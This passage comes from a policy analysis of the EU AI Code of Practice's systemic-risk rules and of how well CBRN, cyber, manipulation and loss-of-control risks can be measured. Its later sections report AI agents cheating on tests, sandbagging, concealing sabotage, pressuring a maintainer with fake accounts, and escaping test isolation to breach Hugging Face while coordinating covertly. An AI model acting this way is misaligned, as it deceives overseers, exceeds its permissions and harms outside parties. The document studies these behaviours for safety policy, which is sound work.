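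The drafters included beliefs in the definition, which makes it easier to cover a propaganda campaign whose effect on any particular decision is hard to trace. The word "strategic" may exclude other harms. A chatbot that flatters millions of lonely users because flattery scored well in training may distort their beliefs, but it is doubtful that anyone is doing so strategically. A company assessing this harm would probably have to treat it as a risk to public mental health, which is not on the compulsory list.

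### How a company looks for other risks

Under Measure 2.1 of the final text, a risk can enter a company's assessment in two ways. The four specified risks enter automatically, so a company can't leave out cyber offence even if it believes its model is poor at hacking. The assessment may still show that the risk is low.

On the second route, the company begins with five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists the risks of these types that could stem from its model and could be systemic, analyses the nature and sources of each, and decides on that basis which are systemic.

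For the first step, the company must consider evidence beyond tests of its own model, such as research literature, incident records, expert interviews or consultations with people affected by models. It must also consider what it knows about similar models, including from monitoring after release, and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

For the second step, Appendix 1.2 distinguishes three "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk from six "contributing" ones. The essential characteristics come straight from the definition in Article 3(65). The word "essential" suggests that a risk must have all three, but the appendix does not specify how many contributing characteristics it needs or how much weight each should have. When in doubt, a company must interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm and the Act's definition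 of systemic risk.

The company must also look at where the risk comes from. Appendix 1.3 lists three groups of possible sources:

- **Capabilities:** these include offensive cyber and CBRN abilities, manipulation, long-term planning, evading oversight, automating AI research, using tools and controlling physical systems.
- **Propensities:** these include discriminatory bias, making things up, ignoring legal duties, seeking power and colluding with other models.
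- **Other sources:** these include access to tools, weak human oversight, safeguards that users can remove, the number of business users and end users, the number and motivation of malicious actors, and the vulnerability of the people or environment that the model affects.

A developer can test for most of the first two groups before release, with varying success. Many items in the third group depend on what other people do with the model.

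### The hiring model on the second route

The company with the biased hiring model would put discrimination on its list at the first step, because non-discrimination is one of the examples it must draw on. At the second step, it might reach roughly the following view of the risk's nature:

| Characteristic | Status | Bias in the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | Doubtful, because older models can have the same bias |
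| Significant impact on the EU market | Essential | Yes, if thousands of employers use products built on the model |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Essential | Yes, because many products can inherit the bias |
| Increases with the model's capabilities | Contributing | Unclear, because a better model may be less biased but employers may trust it with more decisions |
| Increases with reach | Contributing | Yes |
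| Can materialise faster than people can respond | Contributing | Partly, because applicants may lose jobs before anyone compares the results |
| Can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Contributing | Weak, although the same applicants may fail at many employers |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing | Partly, because the company can correct the model but not every past rejection |
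| A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | Contributing | Yes in one sense, because a single update affects every employer |

Among the sources, the company would find discriminatory bias, a large number of business users, and possibly weak human oversight. It could still rule the risk out at the third step using the first row of the table. The company might give the same pairs of applications to an old model and the new one, and find that both mark down applications with foreign names by about the same amount. It could then conclude that the bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and therefore not systemic, however many employers use the model.

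A critic could reply that the company has compared the wrong thing. The old model only ranked applications for a human recruiter, while the new one might interview applicants by voice, check their references and reject them without anyone reviewing the decision. Employers would delegate these tasks only because the model is so capable, so the risk of unreviewed discrimination on this scale may well be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though the bias is old.

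The drafters seem to favour a narrow reading of "specific". In the statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, they urged the Commission to make clear that the extra duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This doesn't settle the hiring case, because the company and its critic could accept that principle and still disagree about which capability matters.

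The company would find it somewhat harder to rule out risks to public mental health by arguing that advanced capabilities are irrelevant to them. A model that remembers months of conversation and speaks naturally may foster more dependence than an older chatbot. But it may take months to find out whether people become dependent, so before release the company would have to rely on shorter studies and experience with similar models.

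In both cases the company makes the first decision itself. Its report to the AI Office must include its assumptions about how people will use the model, but the final text does not expressly require it to give a separate reason for rejecting each risk. A company could therefore describe its process in fairly general terms, and the AI Office might have to ask why it left out a particular risk.

### What the Code shares with the narrow proposal

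The final list looks much like Brundage and Ball's. It covers all five of their risks, with automated AI research included under loss of control, and no longer includes discrimination. But the similarity is weak evidence that they influenced the drafters. The drafters kept discrimination in the first revision after Brundage and Ball's comment, and had received hundreds of other submissions by the time they removed it.

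The Code also uses measurement differently from the proposal. Brundage and Ball would list a risk only if developers can measure it. The final text lists the four risks whether or not developers can measure them, then requires companies to define measurable tiers. Manipulation therefore stays on the list even if a company has no good measure for it, and the company has to develop one.

A company may also estimate the probability and severity of any systemic risk qualitatively, using labels such as "moderate" or "critical". Brundage and Ball wanted objective criteria, but a label like "moderate" may depend heavily on who assigns it.

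Another departure is a recital in which Samwald and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to ignore a serious danger. They applied it particularly to systemic risks for which scientific data do not yet "permit a complete assessment". When companies identify risks, they should therefore consider how adoption and development are likely to continue. The second draft had a similar recital.

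This is nearly the opposite of the observability test. If current adoption rates suggest that half of all employers will use AI screening within two years, the company should consider that projection, even though it can't observe future adoption in the model. The recital doesn't specify how much evidence a projection needs, and companies don't have to carry it out as a separate measure. Its practical effect probably depends on how willing the AI Office is to cite it.

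The Code also treats reach as a contributing characteristic and, through the number of users, as a source of risk. But reach alone can't make a risk systemic, because the risk must still have the three essential characteristics. The AI Office has also encouraged companies to look at actual use. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the Office explained how information about use after release can complement earlier evaluations.

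The Code has no equivalent of Brundage and Ball's damage threshold. A risk must have a "significant impact" on the EU market, but the Code sets no minimum in money or lives. A €1 billion harm could therefore qualify, although it is well below Brundage and Ball's example of $10 billion, while a €20 billion harm could fail to qualify if weaker models cause it just as easily. Irreversibility does count, as one of the six contributing characteristics.

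The final text also has no general test of marginal risk, although the idea appears in some of its rules. For example, a company doesn't have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Protecting the weaker model's weights has little benefit when a thief could get better ones for free. This exemption covers only security, so the company must still assess the systemic risks of releasing its model.

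Companies' own frameworks may also contain marginal-risk clauses, as OpenAI's does. According to CADE, the AI Office said at the July 2026 meeting that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

### Similarly safe or safer models

The closest thing in the Code to Brundage and Ball's marginal-risk test is a rule on "similarly safe or safer models". A company can compare a new model with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk. If the new model qualifies for a given risk, the company doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model for that purpose afterwards. It must still identify and assess the risk itself.

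The drafters changed the rule on similar models several times. The first draft had a loose passage about models with the same capabilities as others already released safely. The second encouraged companies to test less where most AI safety researchers would expect two models to have very similar risks. The third restricted the comparison to models that a company had derived directly from an earlier one, for instance by fine-tuning it. Its drafters warned that defining similar models too broadly could open "a big loop-hole", and asked for criticism.

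The final text dropped the requirement that one model derive from the other, but kept strict conditions for the comparison. The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's publication. The company must know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

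Three conditions then apply to the new model:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in the model's tools or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

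The company must allow a safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as safe, the company has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped.

If the reference model solves 40% of the tasks on a cyber benchmark, a new model that also solves 40% could qualify for cyber offence. A model that solves 48% normally could not, even if it were worse at everything else, unless the company could show that the increase was minor and did not materially add to the risk. A new flagship model will usually outperform its predecessor, so the rule will probably help mainly with smaller or cheaper models.

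This rule avoids much of the unfairness that Brundage and Ball saw in the first draft, because one company's expensive precautions don't normally relieve its competitors of work. A competitor can rarely claim that its model is similarly safe to another company's closed model, because it doesn't know enough about that model's design and safeguards. The rule assumes sufficient knowledge only for a company's own models and for those where it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.

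The rule also limits the drift that a moving baseline can cause. In the earlier example, five models each add eight percentage points to novices' success rate. If each new model also gained eight points on a relevant benchmark, the rule would normally prevent the company from comparing it with the previous one. Even if the comparison were allowed, the risk would stay on the company's list, whereas under Brundage and Ball's test it would not.

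Small gains could still add up across models. A company could treat a one-point gain as minor, put the new model through the rest of the assessment, and use it as the reference for the next. After ten such models, the score would have risen by ten points without any independent external evaluation before release. The third condition should stop this if the company notices that the risk has materially increased, but the rule doesn't expressly require the company to keep comparing new models with the first one.

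The rule also relies on what the final text calls "light-weight" benchmarks. These take fewer resources to run than a full evaluation but may miss abilities that appear only with expert help or more computing time. The AI Office has begun to check the duties that the rule relaxes. Its first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, covered independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

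## How well can the four named risks be measured before release?

The Code of Practice obliges signatories to define measurable tiers for CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, but Hugging Face doubted from the start that anyone knew how to measure all four. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a comment on the first draft, described CBRN risks as remote, loss of control as speculative, and persuasion as too dependent on context to evaluate meaningfully by testing the model alone. Three months later, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted that developers could measure cyber offence, but argued that the other three risks posed "an impossible challenge" for open developers. Open developers publish their models' weights and often share the work of testing, so they need methods that outsiders accept and can repeat. Hugging Face believed that no such methods existed,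 so developers could not prove they had been careful enough.

Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in keeping their developers' obligations light. But its objection is largely factual, and researchers have since produced much evidence on it.

### From a test score to a harm

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions in a written virology test correctly. That score is not yet a risk in the AI Act's sense, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For deliberate misuse, the extra harm that a model causes in a year is roughly

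(N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × H

Here N₁ is the number of people who attempt an attack when the model is available, and p₁ is their chance of success. N₀ and p₀ are the same quantities without the model, and H is the average harm from a successful attack (which a model might also increase). The 90% is evidence about p₁, but only to the extent that the model's answers help the kind of person who would attempt an attack.

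| Step | Example for a biological weapon | What a developer can observe before release |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in the test | The model answers experts' questions about viruses | The test score itself |
| Usefulness to a real person | A novice gets further in the laboratory with the model than without it | The difference between two groups of volunteers, if the developer runs a trial |
| Attempts | Someone with harmful aims decides to try | Nothing in the model, so the developer has to forecast |
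| Success | The attempt produces a working weapon | Success at harmless substitute tasks |
| Harm | People fall ill | Nothing directly, so the developer relies on scenarios |

Most evaluations cover only the first row, and the developer fills in the rest with assumptions. The steps also differ somewhat between the risks. Loss of control needs no attacker, so it depends on how often the model itself acts against its instructions and whether anyone can stop it. A large harm from manipulation may consist of millions of very small ones.

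### CBRN: expert scores and struggling novices

The leading models do very well on written tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on tests of more than 30 models. The models far surpassed people with doctorates in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

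In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

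For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a harmless virus and told participants only the goal of each task, so participants had to work out the methods and materials. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. With AI, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, against 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through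 each procedure before getting stuck.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If 6.6 novices in 100 succeed without AI, the second estimate implies that about 9 would succeed with it, though anything from 5 to 16 would be compatible with the data. A regulator could not tell from this trial whether the models doubled novices' chances of success.

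The range is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is therefore weak evidence that the models were harmless, although the pooled estimate makes a very large effect on novices unlikely.

These results still differ sharply from those of the written tests. One likely reason is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. For example, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded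 an image. But the heaviest AI users did no better at growing cells than the others.

The trial could overstate or understate the chance of success in a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and these steps would make success rarer. But models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and a trained biologist might get far more out of them than these students did. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst case.

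A trial like this also takes too long to fit easily before a release. This one ran for eight weeks, about twice the 20 business days that the Code suggests as a minimum for most evaluations, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. By then the companies had long since released the models. A developer that wants an answer before release will usually have to rely on written tests and smaller studies, which require more assumptions.

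Hugging Face's view that the danger was remote holds up fairly well for novices using the models of mid-2025. The stronger objection, that nobody has a sound way to measure the danger, looks weaker now that a research team has defined success in advance and counted how often it occurred. However, few small developers could pay for such a trial, which involved eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people. The trial also covers only biology, so a developer can learn little from it about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

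### Cyber offence: tests that models outgrow

Tests of cyber offence come closer to the harm itself, because a simulated company network runs real software, and a model that breaks into one has done much of what a real attacker has to do. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes this as a fairly mature field. It cites a set of tests from Meta that builds on industry standards for classifying software weaknesses and methods of attack.

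AISI's hardest test so far, called Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive research. In December 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours without human help. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

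The fictional company had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping attackers. A bank that watches its network closely might notice the same intrusion within an hour. AISI still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original security research that it had not seen from earlier ones. Once a model has solved the hardest available test, that test can't measure how much more dangerous its successor is.

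Scores can also be too high when models cheat. AISI found cheating in its cyber tests by all five models it checked from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Some searched for solutions online, and some attacked systems outside the target, including the one that hosted the test. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

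Suppose a company sets its threshold at 50 out of 100 challenges, and a model solves 52. If the model looked up five answers it could not have worked out, its real score is 47, below the threshold. But if it got those five answers by breaking into the computer running the test, the lower score would offer little reassurance.

The Straits Times reports that AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These cases confirm that people attempt such attacks, which no evaluation of a model can establish. They are less useful for estimating marginal risk, because nobody knows how many of the attackers could have carried out their attacks without AI.

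Hugging Face's position on cyber offence has held up well. In 2024 the company still questioned how the risk related to a model's measurable characteristics outside a particular setting. By 2025 it called cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four risks, and expected developers to reduce the cost of testing by working together. The difficulty since then has been building tests faster than models solve them.

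### Harmful manipulation: small effects on volunteers

Vanschoren considers tests for manipulation to be at an early stage. One of his examples is OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which a model tries to persuade another model to hand over money. Another is OpenDeception, which simulates situations such as telephone fraud and emotional deception. Researchers can repeat these tests cheaply, but a model that deceives another model may not be able to deceive a person.

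Experiments on people give better evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual had less effect. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

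These experiments measure the average effect of a conversation on someone who has agreed to take part. The manipulation of a population also depends on how many people have such a conversation, which the experiments don't measure. Suppose a conversation moves 10 of every 100 volunteers from one side of a question to the other. In a country with 10 million voters, if 1% had such a conversation before a referendum, 10,000 people would change sides. If 30% did, the developer's test result would be the same, but 300,000 people would change sides, which could decide the referendum.

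Even the 10% may not carry over to a real election, where voters can close the window when a chatbot starts to argue and the opposing campaign can use a chatbot too. Some people will return to their old opinion before they vote. Experiments on separate individuals also can't measure a wider loss of trust.

Persuasion is not always manipulation. A model that changes someone's mind about a tax with accurate figures may get the same score as one that uses invented figures. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the models' claims, so their experiments provide some evidence about deception as well as influence. But a misleading argument can consist entirely of true statements, so accuracy is at best a rough substitute for the "strategic distortion" in the Code's definition.

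Hugging Face's 2024 objection was too pessimistic about effects on individuals, because experiments can measure how those effects differ between models. The objection still looks right about effects on society.

In 2025 Hugging Face raised a different objection, saying that no convincing evidence linked the most advanced models' performance to problems such as misinformation on online platforms. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that model size plays a small role in persuasion fits this reasonably well. The finding also means that a developer's tests may understate how persuasive a published model could become, because someone else can train it further after release.

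Hugging Face also complained that developers could decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant, although their commercial interests might conflict with public health. The final Code has a fuller definition, but companies still set their own tiers.

### Loss of control: when the model suspects a test

Loss of control depends on what a model can do without supervision and on whether it tends to act against its instructions. Developers measure the ability much better than the tendency. Vanschoren cites METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours in two years. A model with a longer horizon could do more damage if it acted against its instructions, but the horizon doesn't measure how likely it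 is to do so.

To measure propensity, testers typically give a model an opportunity to misbehave and watch what it does. They might leave a password where the model can find it, forbid its use, and count how often the model uses it anyway. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and a model that detects the test may behave better than usual.

Suppose testers watch 1,000 runs and see no sabotage. If the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, they can be 95% confident that it commits sabotage in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000. Now suppose the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 960 of those runs. A cautious tester who trusts only the other 40 can rule out, with the same confidence, only rates above about 7%, a limit more than 20 times higher.

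In 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report accompanying AISI's publication, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

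A model can wonder whether it is in a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so the cautious tester may be too cautious. Anthropic uses a stricter measure. Investigators examine the model's internal states and count only cases where awareness of a test seems to have shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. It may have made the model more careful, or bolder because nothing seemed to be at stake.

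The problem also affects tests of ability, because a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that this is possible and that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company is trying to make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on transcripts of real internal work.

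Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. AISI examined cases in which a model's earlier work contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as innocent in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference. A tester who saw only the finished work could easily have missed the sabotage.

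Bad behaviour in a test is usually stronger evidence than good behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

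Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model reasons that the situation is unreal. The model seems to have behaved badly because it mistook the real world for a test, whereas researchers usually worry that suspecting a test will make a model behave well.

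### Gaps in the benchmarks

Vanschoren's study, written while the Code was in its third draft, supports Hugging Face's complaint about missing standards. He cites a survey of 144 sets of safety tests, but many cover only a very narrow problem, and many contain questions that may be unreliable because language models wrote them. Older safety research also dealt mostly with harmful content such as biased or toxic text, while the Code emphasises security and misuse. Many existing tests therefore measure something other than the four named risks.

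Without common standards, the large companies have developed their own frameworks, and their results are hard to compare. If one company reports that its model is at "medium" risk for manipulation and another reports "low", the difference may come from the models or only from the tests. Vanschoren recommends common procedures, protection against companies that game the tests, and a review of safety tests about every six months. Even that may be slow for cyber offence, given how long Zero Energy lasted.

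Because CBRN, manipulation and loss of control lack agreed measures, Hugging Face concluded that they should not be compulsory. It suggested moving them to the list of additional risks at least until the Code's next review, which it expected in two years. This would let large developers continue the research if they wished. The main counterargument is that even a quite poor test can improve a decision.

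Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A test catches 6 of those 10 but wrongly flags 9 of the 90 safe ones. A model that fails the test has a 40% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes has about a 5% chance, compared with 10% for an untested model. Developers can concentrate their precautions on 15 models instead of 100. The test does harm only if people treat the remaining 5% as zero and drop precautions they would otherwise have taken.

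OpenAI based its decision to delay Astra on tests that could not establish how many attacks the model would lead to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that evaluation before release "remains necessary" but can no longer be the centre of efforts to control systems like Mythos Preview.

This reply doesn't help a small developer that can't afford the test, but sharing the work might. Hong and colleagues tested models from three companies in a single trial funded by an industry body and a biosecurity funder. Other developers could use a study like that as a starting point for their own models. Hugging Face had itself asked for joint research of this sort, directed from outside the companies.

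### Harm before release

Testing a model can itself lead to harm before release, as it did in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that only its own staff used. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the tests ran in an environment without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Working as many separate agents, the models got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems.

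OpenAI describes these actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models were looking for secret information on Hugging Face's systems that they could use in the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had explained its own role. Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the attack "end to end", and that the company had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

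Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another nonprofit, then investigated from inside OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack over several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's report dates the first unexpected messages between agents to May. In early July the agents caused an outage in an internal service, which prompted a security investigation, but OpenAI still did not grasp the scale of the agents' activity.

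Independent evidence is better for the attack than for the two months before it, for which outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's account. OpenAI restricted METR's investigation to the week of the attack and gave the researchers only a few days on site, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The attack on Hugging Face's systems makes it hard to maintain the company's March 2025 claim that loss of control, as the third draft defined it, was closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. The agents evaded their developer's restrictions, coordinated in secret and harmed an outside company. However, people did not lose control of the models for good, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents were pursuing anything beyond a good test result. Hugging Face's complaint about measurement holds up better, because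 OpenAI had tests of hacking ability and still underestimated what the model would do.

Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In May 2026, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of these cases, the agents escaped from test environments or covered their tracks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed internal models and confidential information to that study. The rate of such cases is unknown because nobody has published how many tasks these agents complete without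 trouble, but 44 cases are too many to treat the July attack as an isolated event.

Brundage and Ball's proposal sets release as the deadline for measurement. This makes sense for manipulation, because a model needs a large audience to manipulate a population. It is also mostly right for CBRN weapons, because few outsiders can ask an internal model for help unless someone steals it. For cyber offence and loss of control, the danger begins before release, when a company gives a capable model tools and access to a computer network that may not be fully isolated.

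The model may have less protection inside the company than it would after release. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. Evaluators remove such guardrails for a good reason, to find out what the model can do without them, but they then depend entirely on the isolation of the test environment. Measuring these two risks early is not enough, because the developer also has to secure the test environment against the abilities it expects to find. A deadline tied to release would never have applied to the research model, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

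## Which harms does a short list leave out?

A company can test its model thoroughly for CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation without learning whether the model rates foreign job applicants lower or makes lonely users more dependent on it. Critics of a short list think such harms are at least as likely as the four on it. Whether they belong on the list depends partly on whether a developer could find them.

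### Thirteen categories from the literature

In the same month as Brundage and Ball's comment, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) published *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a review of academic writing on large-scale harm from AI. They searched three databases for documents that mentioned artificial intelligence together with phrases such as "systemic risk", "societal harm" or "catastrophic risk". The search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, checked the 112 most relevant documents more closely, and kept 86.

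From a quick first reading of these, Uuk and colleagues drew up 13 categories of risk. Comparing their descriptions with the Code of Practice's definitions gives roughly the following picture:

| Category | Do the four specified risks cover it? | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes, under loss of control | Little |
| Warfare | Mostly, under CBRN | Perhaps failures in armed forces' own weapons |
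| Security | Partly, under cyber offence | Arms races and geopolitical instability |
| Democracy | Partly, under harmful manipulation | Loss of trust in institutions that nobody set out to cause |
| Information | Partly, under harmful manipulation | Gradual changes in how people learn and communicate |
| Discrimination | No | Bias and inequality on a large scale |
| Fundamental rights | No, apart from overlaps | Large-scale violations of rights and freedoms |
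| Economy | No | Job losses, inequality, financial instability |
| Environment | No | Pollution and effects on the climate |
| Power | No | Concentration of military, economic or political power |
| Irreversible change | No | Lasting changes to social structures, norms and relationships |
| Governance | No | Failures of oversight because AI is complex and changes quickly |
| Harms to non-humans | No | Large-scale harm to animals, and AI that can suffer |

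Eight of the 13 categories fall outside the four risks and another three fall partly outside. This count doesn't show that the Code misses most of the danger, because Uuk and colleagues listed the categories alphabetically and expressly did not judge how plausible they were, and many of the documents had not been peer-reviewed. The categories also overlap, since one disinformation campaign could count under both democracy and information. Governance is arguably more a reason that other harms go unchecked than a harm itself.

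The search also covered AI in general, and the researchers treated any large-scale threat to society as systemic, so a paper about credit-scoring software could have contributed to the list. The taxonomy is good evidence that academics worry about much more than the four named risks, but it can't show which of those worries are specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

Uuk and colleagues also listed 50 sources of risk, and many of these are not properties of a model. They include people's tendency to trust automated answers too much, dependence on a few providers, and markets in which the winner takes nearly everything. The researchers concluded that systemic harms seldom have a single source and usually build up slowly. If that is right, a developer who tests one model at one moment will miss most of these harms, even with a long list of risks.

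### Failure without an attacker

Hugging Face argued in 2024 that the first draft almost entirely missed unintended failures in widely used products, which it considered the most likely cause of large-scale harm. Three of the draft's six risks assumed a malicious user. But companies were already building general-purpose models into ordinary software and public services, often before the models were ready for that use, and mistakes there can cause harm even when nobody intends it.

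Hugging Face's main example was a hypothetical worldwide outage caused by faulty AI-written code. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a defective update that crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Hugging Face used that outage as an analogy, not as a case of AI failure. Something similar could happen if a model writes code so well that programmers stop checking it closely, and the same flaw ends up in many critical systems.

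Another example was a model that summarises people's histories and legal circumstances well enough for a public office to use it in deciding who gets unemployment benefit. Errors could also compound, so that someone whose records the model summarises wrongly might lose their benefit, fail a tenancy check and have an insurance claim rejected in the same month.

Hugging Face anticipated the objection that a systemic risk must come from high-impact capabilities. It replied that companies use models in this way only because developers market them as able to write secure code or understand a legal file. In its view, the danger therefore comes from the capability, even though nobody would call the capability dangerous. The critic of the biased hiring model reasons the same way.

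A defender of the short list could reply that the harm depends on the product. A software company that sends an unchecked update to millions of computers at once is at fault whoever wrote the code, and it could have tried the update on a few machines first. The model's developer doesn't know which customers will skip that step. But the developer can still measure how often the model writes insecure code, publish the results, and give customers enough access to test the model in their own setting, which is much of what Hugging Face wanted.

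The claim that unintended failure is the *main* source of large-scale harm is harder to assess, because Hugging Face didn't estimate how often such failures would happen or how bad they would be. Some unintended failures also fall within the four risks. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems with no malicious user behind them, and that attack falls under both cyber offence and loss of control.

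The case for adding an omitted harm depends largely on where it can be observed. A developer can test for some of these harms before release, including discriminatory answers, prejudice against dialects and producing abuse images. Emotional dependence and similar harms appear only when many people use a model over time. Economic disruption and concentration of power come from many models and institutions together, so a developer could hardly trace them to its own model even after release.

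### Harms that a developer can test for

CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the digital rights organisation CDT, objected in its December 2024 comments that the first draft put speculative dangers first and discrimination last, although researchers had already documented bias in existing models. Among other work, it cited research by Hofmann and colleagues on how prejudice about dialect predicts a model's decisions about people's character, employability and criminality.

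A developer can test a model for dialect prejudice by writing the same statement in two dialects and asking the model what job each speaker probably has. This is similar to testing a hiring model with paired applications.

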